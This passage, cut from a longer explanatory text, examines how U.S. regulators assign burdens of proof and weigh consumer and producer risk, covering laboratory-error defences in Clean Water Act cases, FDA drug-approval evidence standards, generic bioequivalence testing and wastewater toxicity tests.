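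An authority that wants to keep the right to rely on any one of the three tests can require stronger evidence from each. If it lowers each test's false alarm rate to 1.7%, a compliant firm again has a 5% chance of a false finding. With normally distributed errors, the three tests together would still catch about 95% of violators.

Real tests are seldom fully independent. Three laboratories that analyse the same badly stored sample may all make the same mistake, and three tests that always agree are no better or worse than one. With continuous monitoring, the number of readings matters more than the number of methods. A monitor that wrongly shows a violation once in 10,000 readings will do so about nine times a year. At Hayden, errors at that rate would explain fewer than 100 of the 19,727 reported violations, so the owners could not plausibly have blamed chance. A plant with ten reported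 violations a year might have a good defence, because most of them could be errors.

### When a company disputes its own report

Under the Clean Water Act, a company may not discharge pollutants into a river without a permit. The permit sets limits, and the company must test its own wastewater and send certified results to the authorities. Liability is strict, so the company is liable even for accidental violations. At the time of the cases below, it could be fined up to $25,000 a day for each violation.

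The authorities therefore often get their proof from the company they are suing. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), the company argued that sampling errors had produced the violations it reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, would not let it contradict its own reports. The judges thought that the system depended on accurate reports, and that allowing this defence would take up countless hours of court time and reward "sloppy laboratory practices".

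On this view, the report is conclusive and the company bears the whole risk of a false alarm from its own laboratory. A reasonable argument for this is that the company chooses the laboratory and can pay for a better one. But the company can then face a heavy penalty for a discharge that never happened.

The Third Circuit, whose territory includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, considered such a claim in *United States of America v. Allegheny Ludlum Corporation* (Becker, 2004). A steelmaker had reported too much zinc in its waste water and said it could not find the cause. In February 1996 it began splitting samples between its own laboratory and two outside ones. The two outside laboratories got similar results, and both found much less zinc than the steelmaker's own laboratory did.

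The next month, the company tried to find out which step had gone wrong. Before measuring zinc, a laboratory digests the sample by treating it with chemicals. The outside laboratories again found little zinc in samples they digested themselves, but they found as much as the company had in samples its laboratory had already digested. This suggested that a chemical used in the company's digestion step was contaminated. After the company changed that chemical, the excess zinc disappeared from its reports.

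The trial judge had refused to consider laboratory error as a defence to liability. The company owed a total of $8.2 million for 1,122 days of violations, including the zinc violations. The Third Circuit set aside part of the judgment and sent the zinc claims back so that the company could present its evidence. The court reasoned that strict liability relieves the government of proving intent, but not of proving that the discharge broke the permit.

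Lawyers call this the "laboratory error defence", which suggests that the company has to prove the error. Becker rejected that idea in a footnote. A report of a violation satisfies the government's burden of production and is enough for the government to win if the company offers nothing in reply. If the company does offer evidence of a mistake, the government still has the burden of persuasion, so the company should win when the evidence is evenly balanced.

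Trial courts in the same region had been much less welcoming. They said a company had a "heavy burden" to show faulty analysis, and they demanded direct evidence of error. No company in the cases Becker reviewed had produced enough evidence to get to trial. He found the reasoning of one of those decisions persuasive but didn't say whether its heavy burden should still apply, even though that burden is hard to reconcile with his footnote.

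Becker limited the ruling to companies that had reported too much pollution. A company that reports too little and then blames its laboratory is only saying that it did not know about the violation, which is no excuse under strict liability. He also doubted that the defence would encourage carelessness, since no company wants to report and pay for violations that did not happen. A company with a bad laboratory would still face penalties for poor monitoring.

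This works well when the error runs in one direction, like the one caused by the contaminated chemical, but less well when a laboratory errs in both. In an earlier New Jersey case, split samples showed that the company's results were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Suppose such a laboratory reports ten violations that did not happen and misses ten that did. If its reports are conclusive, the company pays for the right number of violations, though on the wrong days. If the company may contest the reports, it will challenge the ten false violations and have little reason to look for the ten missed ones. The rules require the company to correct any errors it discovers, but they cannot make it search equally hard for both kinds.

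The Supreme Court vacated the *Union Oil* decision in 1988 on other grounds. The government still relied on the reasoning of *Union Oil* in the steel case, and the Third Circuit rejected that reasoning only for reports that overstate pollution. That ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, so a company's right to dispute its own figures can depend on where it is sued.

In 1989, Koorse advised companies to print the margin of error beside each reading, because courts had been holding them to results that they had certified without qualification. A report of "11, plus or minus 2" against a limit of 10 would at least make clear that the company was not admitting to a violation.

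## New drugs: the applicant must prove the drug works

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, that the drug is safe and that it works. If the evidence leaves too much doubt, the drug stays off the market, whereas a plant in the pollution cases could keep running until someone proved a violation.

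The consumer's risk here is the chance that FDA approves a drug that does not work, and the producer's risk is the chance that it refuses one that does. Patients bear much of both risks, because a sick person who cannot get an effective drug may lose far more than the company that made it.

### What counts as proof

Before 1962 a company had to show only that its drug was safe. That year Congress required proof of effectiveness as well. The company needs "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Letters from doctors praising the drug would not meet this standard, however many the company submitted. Unlike preponderance, the standard specifies a kind of evidence and does not set a required probability.

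An adequate and well-controlled trial separates the drug's effect from other reasons patients improve, such as the natural course of the disease or the placebo effect. In the usual design, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, conceal from patients and doctors who is getting which, and compare the groups on an outcome chosen in advance. FDA's draft guide for applicants, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also allows comparisons with another drug, another dose, no treatment or past patients. It warns that careless execution can disqualify a well-designed trial. For example, a trial may not count if a side effect reveals who is taking the drug and the outcome is how far patients can walk in six minutes.

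The null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect. A trial usually succeeds only if the chance that a useless drug would do at least as well is 2.5% or less (the one-sided alpha). Suppose 100 of 200 patients recover on the placebo and 116 of 200 on the drug. The best estimate is that eight more patients in every hundred recover on the drug, but a useless drug would have about a 5% chance of doing at least this well, so the trial fails. With 500 patients in each group and the same recovery rates, that chance would be about 0.5%, and the trial would succeed.

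An ambiguous result therefore counts against the applicant, even when the drug probably works. The applicant can reduce the risk of such a result by paying for a larger trial, but it cannot change alpha on its own.

### Two trials and one chance in 1,600

For decades FDA generally read the 1962 law as requiring at least two trials, "each convincing on its own", as FDA put it in a 2019 draft. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

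Requiring success in two trials also raises the risk of rejecting a drug that works. If each trial has 80% power, a working drug passes both 64% of the time, so the producer's risk is 36%. At 90% power, it passes both 81% of the time, and the risk falls to 19%. A company that wants an 80% chance of passing both needs about 89% power in each, which requires about 30% more patients per trial than 80% power does.

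The figure of 1 in 1,600 also assumes the company runs only two trials. If it could run three and rely on any two successes, a useless drug would pass about once in 540 attempts. This is a good reason for FDA to consider every relevant trial, including the failures, as the 2026 draft says it will.

One larger trial with an alpha of 1 in 1,600 could match both error rates of the two-trial rule with about a fifth fewer patients in total, so arithmetic alone does not justify the rule. The better argument for it is that a single trial can have a hidden flaw that adding patients will not fix. FDA notes that two identical trials may share such a flaw, and that two different ones are less likely to. For instance, a company might test a diabetes drug first in patients who rely on diet and exercise and then in patients who already take other medicines.

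### The move towards one trial

In 1997 Congress expressly allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as successful trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Approvals on less evidence later became common. Robert Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) covers all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017 on, drugs were most often approved on a single supporting study.

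In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and the head of its biologics centre, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default requirement for approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept that a second trial cuts false positives for inert substances from 250 to 6 in 10,000. They argue that companies now understand how their drugs work and seldom test inert substances, and that two trials prove little if both use a poor comparison treatment or a dubious outcome. They would still ask for a second trial in some cases, such as when a drug's mechanism is unclear.

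Whether they are right depends largely on the base rate, the share of effective drugs among those entering these trials. The table shows results for 1,000 drugs in trials with 90% power, leaving out any confirmatory evidence.

| Drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Share of approved drugs that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | one | 450 | 12 or 13 | 2.7% |
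| 500 | two | 405 | fewer than 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | one | 90 | 22 or 23 | 20% |
| 100 | two | 81 | fewer than 1 | 0.7% |

When half the drugs work, requiring a second trial rejects 45 good drugs and about 12 useless ones that would have passed with one trial. When only a tenth work, it rejects 9 good drugs and about 22 useless ones. Prasad and Makary's case for requiring only one trial is therefore strong for a drug with a well-understood target and weak for a speculative one. Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that FDA approved in 2001 based on patients' blood counts. But a drug with so large an effect would pass two trials almost as easily as one, so the example mostly supports dropping the second trial to save time and money.

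FDA's revised draft guidance, published in June 2026, sets out two ways a company can rely on a single trial. The company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from trials in a related disease or of similar drugs. Otherwise it needs a "highly persuasive" trial, with a result such as longer survival, consistent findings across groups of patients and few missing data. Early research on the drug may then be enough confirmation. Reviewers may still recommend a second trial if, for example, the first left out age groups who will take the drug, but the company can propose a better single trial instead.

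Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* points out that the draft does not make one trial the default. The health department, however, described one good late-stage trial with confirmatory evidence as generally sufficient "in many cases". The draft is also not binding. The comment period ran to 22 September, and the draft will replace FDA's 1998 guidance only when the agency issues a final version. A company planning its trials therefore has a recognised route to approval with one trial but no right to it, and FDA advises the company to settle whether one trial will be enough before that trial starts.

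Both of the policy's sponsors also left the FDA, Prasad at the end of April and Makary in May. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner, later wrote to a member of Congress that two other articles by the pair were not official policy, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported that Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, and that the health department named Sara Brenner to succeed him.

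FDA is also more open to Bayesian statistics and issued separate draft guidance on them in January 2026. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how likely various effects of the drug are before the trial, and updates it with the results. This gives a probability that the drug works, which corresponds more closely to a standard of proof than the result of a significance test does. But the choice of prior can greatly change how much the applicant has to prove. In the table, success in one trial makes a drug 97% likely to work if it started at 50%, but only 80% likely if it started at 10%. A company gains from an optimistic prior, so FDA wants to agree on the prior and the success criteria when the trial is designed.

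### Kaplow's model for future conduct

In Kaplow's test for licences and drug approvals, the tribunal weighs the gain from refusing harmful applicants against the loss from refusing harmless ones, because it cannot tell the two apart with certainty. Refusing even a harmful applicant also means losing the private benefit of the activity.

For any given strength of evidence, the tribunal should refuse an application when the gain from refusal exceeds the loss. The gain is the number of harmful applicants, times the chance that a harmful applicant would produce this evidence, times the amount by which the harm exceeds the benefit. The loss is the number of harmless applicants, times the chance that a harmless applicant would produce the same evidence, times the benefit.

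The numbers of applicants and the evidence together give the probability q that this applicant is harmful. If both kinds of applicant get the same private benefit, the tribunal should refuse when

q × (harm − benefit) > (1 − q) × benefit

which simplifies to

q > benefit / harm

If the harm is 100 and the benefit is 10, refusal is right once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. A tribunal that applied a preponderance standard, and so refused only when harm was more likely than not, would admit applicants with a 40% chance of causing harm, for an average loss of 40 against a gain of 10.

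The base rate determines how much evidence it takes to reach a 10% probability that an applicant is harmful. If one applicant in 100 is harmful, the tribunal should refuse only on evidence at least 11 times as likely to come from a harmful applicant as from a harmless one. If half are harmful, it should refuse unless the evidence is at least nine times as likely to come from a harmless applicant as from a harmful one. An applicant who brings no evidence should then lose, as in a permission regime.

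The threshold can also be above 50%. If the harm is 12 and the benefit still 10, the tribunal should refuse only when the probability of harm exceeds 83%, because even a harmful applicant does net damage of only 2. In Kaplow's example of driving licences, an examiner should demand more assurance from someone who will carry hazardous substances than from an ordinary driver. Similarly, a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment may deserve approval on modest evidence if its side effects are mild, while a new sleeping pill that might cause liver failure does not.

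This calculation assumes a fixed pool of applicants, but Kaplow adds that approval rules also influence what companies develop. Prasad and Makary hope that cheaper approval will bring a surge of new drugs. They estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. If a trial costs $30 million and a worthless compound has a 2.5% chance of passing, a company would profit on average from running one trial if approval were worth more than $1.2 billion. If the compound had to pass two trials, approval would have to be worth about $49 billion. The need for confirmatory evidence blocks some of these attempts, but a one-trial rule could still attract weaker drugs and so lower the base rate that justifies the rule.

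### A different alpha for each disease

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat applied the same kind of reasoning to alpha in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). They compared the harm of approving a useless drug, which exposes patients to side effects without benefit, with the harm of rejecting an effective one, which leaves patients with the disease. They estimated both harms from US data on death and disability, assumed each drug had a 50% chance of working, and looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

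The calculation covered 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best alpha was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

John Kaplan's formula shows what these figures imply about the two errors. The next table assumes that the drug has a 50% chance of working before the trial, and that the trial is large enough for 90% power at the usual alpha. It gives the probability that the drug works if the result falls exactly at the cut-off, where approval and refusal should be equally good.

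| One-sided alpha | Probability that the drug works at the cut-off | Implied judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | refusing a good drug is about 21 times as bad as approving a useless one |
| 2.5% | 75% | approving a useless drug is 3 times as bad as refusing a good one |
| 1.2% | 89% | approving a useless drug is about 8 times as bad as refusing a good one |

These weights only roughly match the paper's, because Isakov and her colleagues also let the trial size vary. Still, a weight of 21 is not absurd for a disease that usually kills within a year, if the drug's side effects are bearable.

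The assumption that a drug has an even chance of working is harder to accept. If only a tenth of candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer work, an alpha of 25% would approve about 225 useless drugs for every 100 good ones. Doctors could not tell which were which, and patients might take a useless drug instead of joining a trial of a better one. The share of candidates that work might also fall further, since a company with a worthless compound would have one chance in four of approval. Insurers and taxpayers, as well as patients, would also pay for the useless drugs.

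The comparison with 2.5% also depends on how many trials FDA requires. Under the two-trial rule, the overall chance of approving a useless drug was 0.0625%, far below the paper's optimal figure even for prostate cancer. FDA looks too aggressive on prostate cancer only if it accepts a single trial at the usual alpha and gives no weight to confirmatory evidence.

FDA now accepts the principle but hasn't adopted the numbers. Under the 2026 draft, a company may need an alpha below 2.5% when little is known in advance about whether the drug works. The agency may allow a higher alpha after considering the consequences of both errors, how severe and rare the disease is, and whether other treatments exist. FDA reports that many patients with serious diseases would accept less certainty in return for earlier access. The draft sets no maximum alpha, so the company and FDA reviewers still negotiate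 how much weight to give each error.

### Withdrawing an approval

FDA can withdraw an ordinary drug approval if new information, considered with the old, reveals a "lack of substantial evidence" that the drug is effective. The agency has to come forward with a case, as EPA does when it cancels a pesticide. But it does not have to prove that the drug doesn't work, which would be far harder than showing that good evidence is missing.

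The burden of proving that a drug works mattered most after 1962, because Congress applied the new standard to drugs already on sale. Expert panels reviewed about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs and found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). The Court allowed FDA to withdraw a drug without a hearing if its maker could not point to any adequate and well-controlled trial.

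A recent example is Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, which lets a company start selling a drug on an early sign of benefit if it then runs a trial to confirm it. In the first trial, of 463 women, just over a third of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on the placebo. In the confirming trial, of about 1,700 women, 11.0% on the drug and 11.5% on the placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, and babies in the drug group were no healthier.

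FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in 2020. The maker replied that most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth, so the drug might still help women at higher risk. The trial could not rule this out. But the statute allows FDA to withdraw an accelerated approval when the required trial "fails to verify" the benefit, so the agency did not have to prove that Makena helped no one. FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market, and the agency withdrew approval in April 2023.

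About four years had passed since the company announced the results of the second trial. The company had to justify the drug but could keep selling it during the dispute, while pregnant women bore the consumer's risk. In December 2022 Congress replaced the formal hearing for such cases with a shorter procedure and let FDA require the confirming trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

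## Generic drugs: proving that two products are equivalent

When a medicine loses its patent protection, other companies may sell copies of it, known as generics. A generic company has to show that its product is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it delivers the drug into the blood at about the same rate and in about the same total amount. It does not have to repeat the trials that showed the original works. The applicant still needs permission and carries the burden of persuasion, but it now has to prove that a difference is absent, which an ordinary significance test can't do.

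In the usual study, 18 to 60 healthy volunteers take both products, according to *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products*. Half take the generic first and the brand once the drug has left their bodies, and the other half do the reverse. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) recommends 12 to 18 blood samples per dose for most drugs. Researchers use the samples to calculate each volunteer's total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration.

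### Why finding no difference proves little

Suppose a generic delivers 25% more drug than the brand, and that exposure to the drug varies by about 28% from one dose to the next in the same person. A study of 48 volunteers would find no statistically significant difference only 2% of the time. This would happen 20% of the time with 24 volunteers and about half the time with 12. If sloppy blood handling doubled the standard error of the 24-person study, it would happen 71% of the time.

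A regulator that approved every generic showing "no significant difference" from the original drug would therefore reward bad studies. The producer's risk would be fixed, because an identical generic would fail 5% of the time whatever the size of the study. The consumer's risk would rise as the applicant paid for fewer volunteers, and the applicant would do best with very few.

Under the federal statute, a generic is bioequivalent if the rate and extent of absorption "do not show a significant difference" from the brand's. This wording can lead to this mistake if "significant" is read as "statistically significant", but the word can also mean large enough to matter, and FDA's method fits that meaning. An older FDA text in *General Guidances* calls the standard null hypothesis "not appropriate to assess bioequivalence".

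### The power approach and the 75/75 rule

For years, the usual remedy was to add a check on the study's sensitivity. Under this "power approach", a generic passed if the study found no significant difference and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference large enough to matter. Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987) that the check did not work properly.

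In one example, the products may differ by up to 20 units and the study finds a difference of 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not statistically significant and the generic passes. If the standard error is 2, the difference is significant and the generic fails, so a company could lose its approval because its study was more precise, even though the difference is only half of what the rule allows.

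The power approach also did not hold the consumer's risk at any known level. Many users believed the risk was 5%, the level of the significance test, and others believed it was 20%, which is 100% minus the required power of 80%. Schuirmann calculated that the maximum risk was about 6% with 12 volunteers and nearly 10% with 42, and that it approached 20% only in very large studies.

For a time, FDA also used the simpler 75/75 rule, which required at least 75% of volunteers to get between 75% and 125% as much drug from the generic as from the brand. The result depended heavily on how much each person's exposure varied from dose to dose. If exposure varies by 30%, only about 46% of volunteers would fall in that range when the brand is compared with itself, so the brand would almost certainly fail. If exposure varies by only 5%, a generic that delivers 20% too little would keep about 82% of volunteers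 in the range and usually pass. In both cases, enrolling more volunteers would make the wrong result more likely.

In 1992 FDA recommended Schuirmann's alternative, as the agency recounts in its draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022).

### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's procedure starts from the null hypothesis that the products differ too much. Let R be the generic's average exposure divided by the brand's. Under the limits that FDA normally uses, the company has to disprove two claims, each at the 5% level:

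- the generic delivers too little, so R is 0.80 or less;
- the generic delivers too much, so R is 1.25 or more.

Analysts work with logarithms, on which scale the limits are −0.223 and +0.223. This is why the upper limit is 1.25 and not 1.20. The limits are equally far from zero, so the verdict would be the same if someone swapped the two products. Let d be the logarithm of the observed ratio and SE its standard error. The company disproves both claims if

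(d + 0.223) / SE ≥ 1.645 and (0.223 − d) / SE ≥ 1.645

which rearranges to

d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −0.223 and d + 1.645 × SE ≤ 0.223

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, which leaves out 5% at each end. A generic therefore passes exactly when the whole 90% interval for the ratio lies between 0.80 and 1.25. This is guarded acceptance with a limit on each side and a guard band of 1.645 standard errors (slightly more in small studies).

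The risk of wrongly approving a generic is at most 5%, even though the study uses two tests at 5% each, because the generic has to pass both and cannot deliver both too little and too much. If it delivers too much, FDA will approve it by mistake only if the study wrongly rejects the claim that R is 1.25 or more, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the other test as well cannot raise that figure, and the same reasoning applies if the generic delivers too little. The two risks could add up to 10% if the company had to pass only one of the tests, as a pollution authority does when it may rely on any of several. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) gives the general theorem for "intersection-union" tests, in which every part must succeed.

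When a generic has to match the brand on both total exposure and peak concentration, the consumer's risk stays at or below 5%, but the producer's risk rises. A good generic with a 90% chance of passing each measure has an 80% to 90% chance of passing both.

Suppose that three studies each find a ratio of 1.05.

| Standard error (log scale) | 90% interval for the ratio | Significant difference? | Equivalence shown? |
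|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.86 to 1.28 | no | no |
| 0.08 | 0.92 to 1.20 | no | yes |
| 0.02 | 1.02 to 1.09 | yes | yes |

With a standard error of 0.12, the generic fails because the data are compatible with a product that is 28% too strong. The study does not show that the products are inequivalent, and a later study might still establish that they are equivalent. With a standard error of 0.02, the study detects a difference and also shows that it is small enough for the products to count as equivalent. As *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out, tests for a difference and tests for equivalence are not mutually exclusive.

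### What a larger study buys

The next table is again for the drug that varies by 28%, for which a study of 24 volunteers gives a standard error of 0.08. The calculations assume the variability is known, so the smallest study would do somewhat worse in practice.

| Volunteers | Identical generic wrongly rejected | Generic 5% stronger wrongly rejected | Generic 25% stronger wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
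| 12 | 74% | 77% | 4% |
| 24 | 25% | 34% | 5% |
| 48 | 2% | 8% | 5% |

The consumer's risk stays at or below 5%, however small or noisy the study is. It is far lower for a worse product. For example, a generic that is 40% too strong would pass the 24-person study about once in 1,000 attempts. A weak study leaves the company with a higher risk that an equivalent product will fail, and the company can decide how much to spend on reducing that risk. In its 2022 draft, FDA said the applicant is responsible for adequately powering the study and recommended a power of at least 80%, which leaves a producer's risk of up to 20%.

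A larger study helps much less if the generic is close to the limit. A product that is 20% stronger than the brand is legally equivalent, but it would fail about 73% of the time with 96 volunteers. To pass in the 24-person study, the generic's observed average would have to be between about 9% below and 10% above the brand's, which is a narrower range than the 20% less to 25% more that people sometimes say generics may deliver.

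The 4% in the table shows that the procedure is slightly stricter than it needs to be in small studies. The statisticians Hauck and Anderson had proposed a more powerful test whose p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. Schuirmann objected that a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, which is far from disproving either claim, would get a combined value of 0.04 and pass. He conceded that their test had advantages in moderately imprecise studies and thought a compromise might be best.

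Reversing the null hypothesis protects the public from noise, but not from mistakes that make the products look alike. If a clinic accidentally gave some volunteers the brand both times, the generic would look closer to the brand than it is. Laboratories must keep samples of both products for five years, which makes it possible to check what the volunteers took. Companies may not drop a volunteer's results just because the results are unusual, and they must send FDA every study of the same formulation, including the failures. Otherwise, a company could repeat the study until one passed and submit only that one.

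### Choosing the margin

No study can prove that two products are exactly the same, because some difference will always be too small for it to detect. Anyone who reverses a null hypothesis therefore has to say how large a difference would matter. OSHA's early cancer policy, which presumed that no dose was safe, set no such margin. If it had presumed a risk of at least one in a thousand, a large enough study could in principle have overturned the presumption.

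Schuirmann wrote that experts in medicine and drug absorption should choose the margin, "not … the statistician!" FDA describes the range of 80% to 125% as a clinical judgment that products outside it should be kept off the market. The same range applies to many different drugs, so it can't reflect exactly how much a given difference would harm patients taking each one.

The margin can matter as much as the significance level. If the limits were 0.70 and 1.43, the study with a standard error of 0.12 would pass at the same 5% level. If they were 0.90 and 1.11, a company with an identical generic would need about 4.5 times as many volunteers for the same chance of approval. A wide margin exposes patients to larger differences between products, while a narrow one makes generics more expensive to develop and may keep some equivalent ones off the market.

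The margin also applies only to comparisons with the brand. If one generic delivers 10% less drug than the brand and another delivers 10% more, the second delivers 22% more than the first. A pharmacy can switch a patient between them even though neither company had to compare the two generics.

A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two one-sided tests. Researchers use it when a new treatment may be better than the old one but must not be much worse, often because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The margin is the largest shortfall allowed. Suppose an old antibiotic cures 80% of patients and 60% would recover without treatment. With a margin of 20 percentage points or more, a useless drug could count as non-inferior. A margin of 10 points would preserve half of the old drug's benefit. If 78% of 400 patients recover on the new drug and 80% of 400 on the old one, the upper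 limit of the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall is 7.6 points, so the new drug passes with a 10-point margin but fails with a 5-point one.

When a trial is run carelessly and many patients in both groups skip their pills, the groups' results become more alike. This makes it harder for an applicant to show that its drug is better than a placebo, but easier to show that it is not much worse than the old drug.

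### Highly variable drugs and drugs with little room for error

The FDA calls a drug highly variable if exposure or peak concentration varies by 30% or more within the same person. Doubling the variation quadruples the number of volunteers needed for the same precision, so a study of a drug that varies by 60% would need about 190 people to match the 48-person study. Many companies would not run a study that large, even for a perfect copy.

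The FDA allows wider limits for these highly variable drugs. Volunteers take the brand at least twice to show how much it varies within the same person, and the limits widen with that variation. In the agency's usual formula, the limits on the log scale are 0.893 times the brand's within-person standard deviation on either side of zero. For a drug with a within-person coefficient of variation of 60%, the limits are about 0.61 and 1.64, although the observed ratio must still lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

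Supporters of wider limits argue that patients already tolerate large swings from one dose of the brand to the next. But random swings average out over weeks of treatment, whereas a generic that is 20% too strong is too strong every day. The condition on the observed ratio only partly addresses this objection.

Wider limits also once again reward poor measurement, because noisy data on the brand make it look more variable than it is. In the 2022 draft, FDA told applicants to make sure extreme values did not inflate the variability.

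FDA uses stricter limits for narrow therapeutic index drugs, for which a small change in dose or concentration can cause life-threatening harm or serious treatment failure. If such a drug varies by 10%, the limits are about 0.90 and 1.11. The company must also compare how much the generic and the brand vary within each person, because a product with the right average can still be dangerous if its doses are erratic.

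### Current rules

FDA published final versions of its two main guidance documents on 28 May 2026. *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) replaced a version from 2001. Under the standard rule, the upper end of the interval can be no higher than 125.00%, so a result of 125.01% fails. The guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another method that satisfies the law.

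*Switching Design for Assessment of Interchangeability in Biosimilar Studies* describes the 80% to 125% range as a standard that most regulators require. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared standards for drug regulators, completed a guideline on ordinary tablets and capsules in 2024, and the FDA adopted it that October. A second ICH guideline, *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), covers products sold in several strengths. A company that has proved equivalence for one strength may be able to skip volunteer studies for the others if they contain the same ingredients in the same proportions and dissolve similarly.

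Regulators have not yet agreed on common rules for highly variable and narrow therapeutic index drugs. European guidance widens the limits only for peak concentration, and never beyond about 0.70 to 1.43. A generic of a highly variable drug can therefore pass in the United States and fail in Europe on the same data. Zhang, Tampal and Raines (2025), in *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline*, estimated that ICH would have a draft of common rules ready for consultation in June 2027.

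## Wastewater toxicity: reversing the null hypothesis

A generic drug company has to prove equivalence before it sells its product, whereas the authorities have to prove that a sewage plant already operating under a discharge permit broke a limit. In 2010, however, EPA offered regulators a way to analyse one kind of wastewater test with the statistics used for generic drugs, so that the effluent (discharged wastewater) counts as toxic unless the data show otherwise. California adopted this approach statewide, but its courts have not yet settled whether the state may use it in federal permits.

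### Water fleas in diluted wastewater

Limits on single pollutants can miss harm from a mixture or an unlisted substance. Regulators therefore also use descriptive limits such as "no toxic pollutants in toxic amounts", which they check with whole effluent toxicity tests. A laboratory keeps small organisms in diluted effluent and compares them with a control group in clean water. Acute tests count deaths, while chronic tests also measure growth or reproduction. For the chronic water flea test, EPA's *Daphnid, Ceriodaphnia dubia, Survival and Reproduction Test* (2002) specifies animals less than 24 hours old at the start and a duration of about seven days, long enough for three broods.

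Under the traditional analysis, the laboratory tests a control and at least five concentrations of effluent. The null hypothesis is that the effluent does no harm. The analyst looks for the highest concentration with no statistically significant effect, the no-observed-effect concentration (NOEC). If the NOEC is lower than the concentration the permit assumes in the river after mixing, the effluent counts as toxic. For chronic tests, the federal rules also approve the IC25, an estimate of the concentration that cuts growth or reproduction by 25%.

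### False alarms in clean water

The significance level is normally 5%, so about one clean sample in twenty should fail. Moore, Canton and Grimes (2000) checked this in *Investigating the Incidence of Type I Errors for Chronic Whole Effluent Toxicity*. Municipal dischargers hired 16 laboratories to run the water flea test on clean water made to EPA's recipe but disguised as ordinary samples. Two tests were invalid because the control animals did badly. Six of the 14 valid tests indicated toxicity, a false alarm rate of 43%.

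If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, six or more false alarms in 14 tests would happen in about one in 30,000 studies, and the researchers found no plausible cause for the excess. They called the rate six times what they had expected, although the observed 43% is more than eight times 5%. Part of the excess may come from the scoring, since a sample could fail on either the NOEC or the IC25, which gave it more than one chance to fail. With only 14 tests, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 71%.

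EPA's study of clean samples found a false positive rate of only 1.3%, and no test method had a rate above 5%. The laboratories didn't know which samples were clean, but they knew they were taking part in a study. Those in Moore's study thought they were doing routine work and may have taken less care. EPA also revised the test methods in 2002, so Moore's figure may be out of date.

Electricity companies and groups representing other dischargers challenged four of the revised methods, including the water flea test. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *Edison Electric Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph, 2004). The dischargers alleged false positive rates between 12.5% and 56%, using essentially the same data from which EPA calculated a rate of 1.3%. EPA counted only findings of toxicity in clean water, whereas the dischargers counted every result above the median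 for a given sample.

Their main concern was permits that allow some toxicity. Regulators often express toxicity in units that rise as the effluent gets more harmful. A plant with a limit of 3 units might discharge effluent that usually measures 2 but sometimes measures 4. Randolph called this a matter of precision, not of false positives, and noted that the same variation lets some violators pass. He was right that a result above the median is not in itself an error. But the plant in the example still faces a producer's risk, which is no smaller because some violators pass elsewhere.

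The dischargers had also exaggerated the variation by converting results to toxicity units before calculating it. One set of results had a standard deviation of 147% of the mean on their method but 43% on EPA's, within the range for chemical tests already in use. They also could not show that the tests missed the true toxicity, because toxicity in this sense has no value apart from the test that measures it. Randolph added that EPA had given dischargers the benefit of the doubt by limiting false positives to 5% while allowing up to 20% false negatives. He rejected an argument that the methods had to meet the *Daubert* standard, since the rules of evidence govern trials, not rulemaking.

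The court approved the methods but no particular result, so a plant facing penalties has one defence left. It can argue that a result was wrong, as the steelmaker did with its zinc readings, but it cannot challenge the validity of the method. Because toxicity has no independent true value, the plant would probably have to show that the laboratory made a mistake or that repeat tests gave different results.

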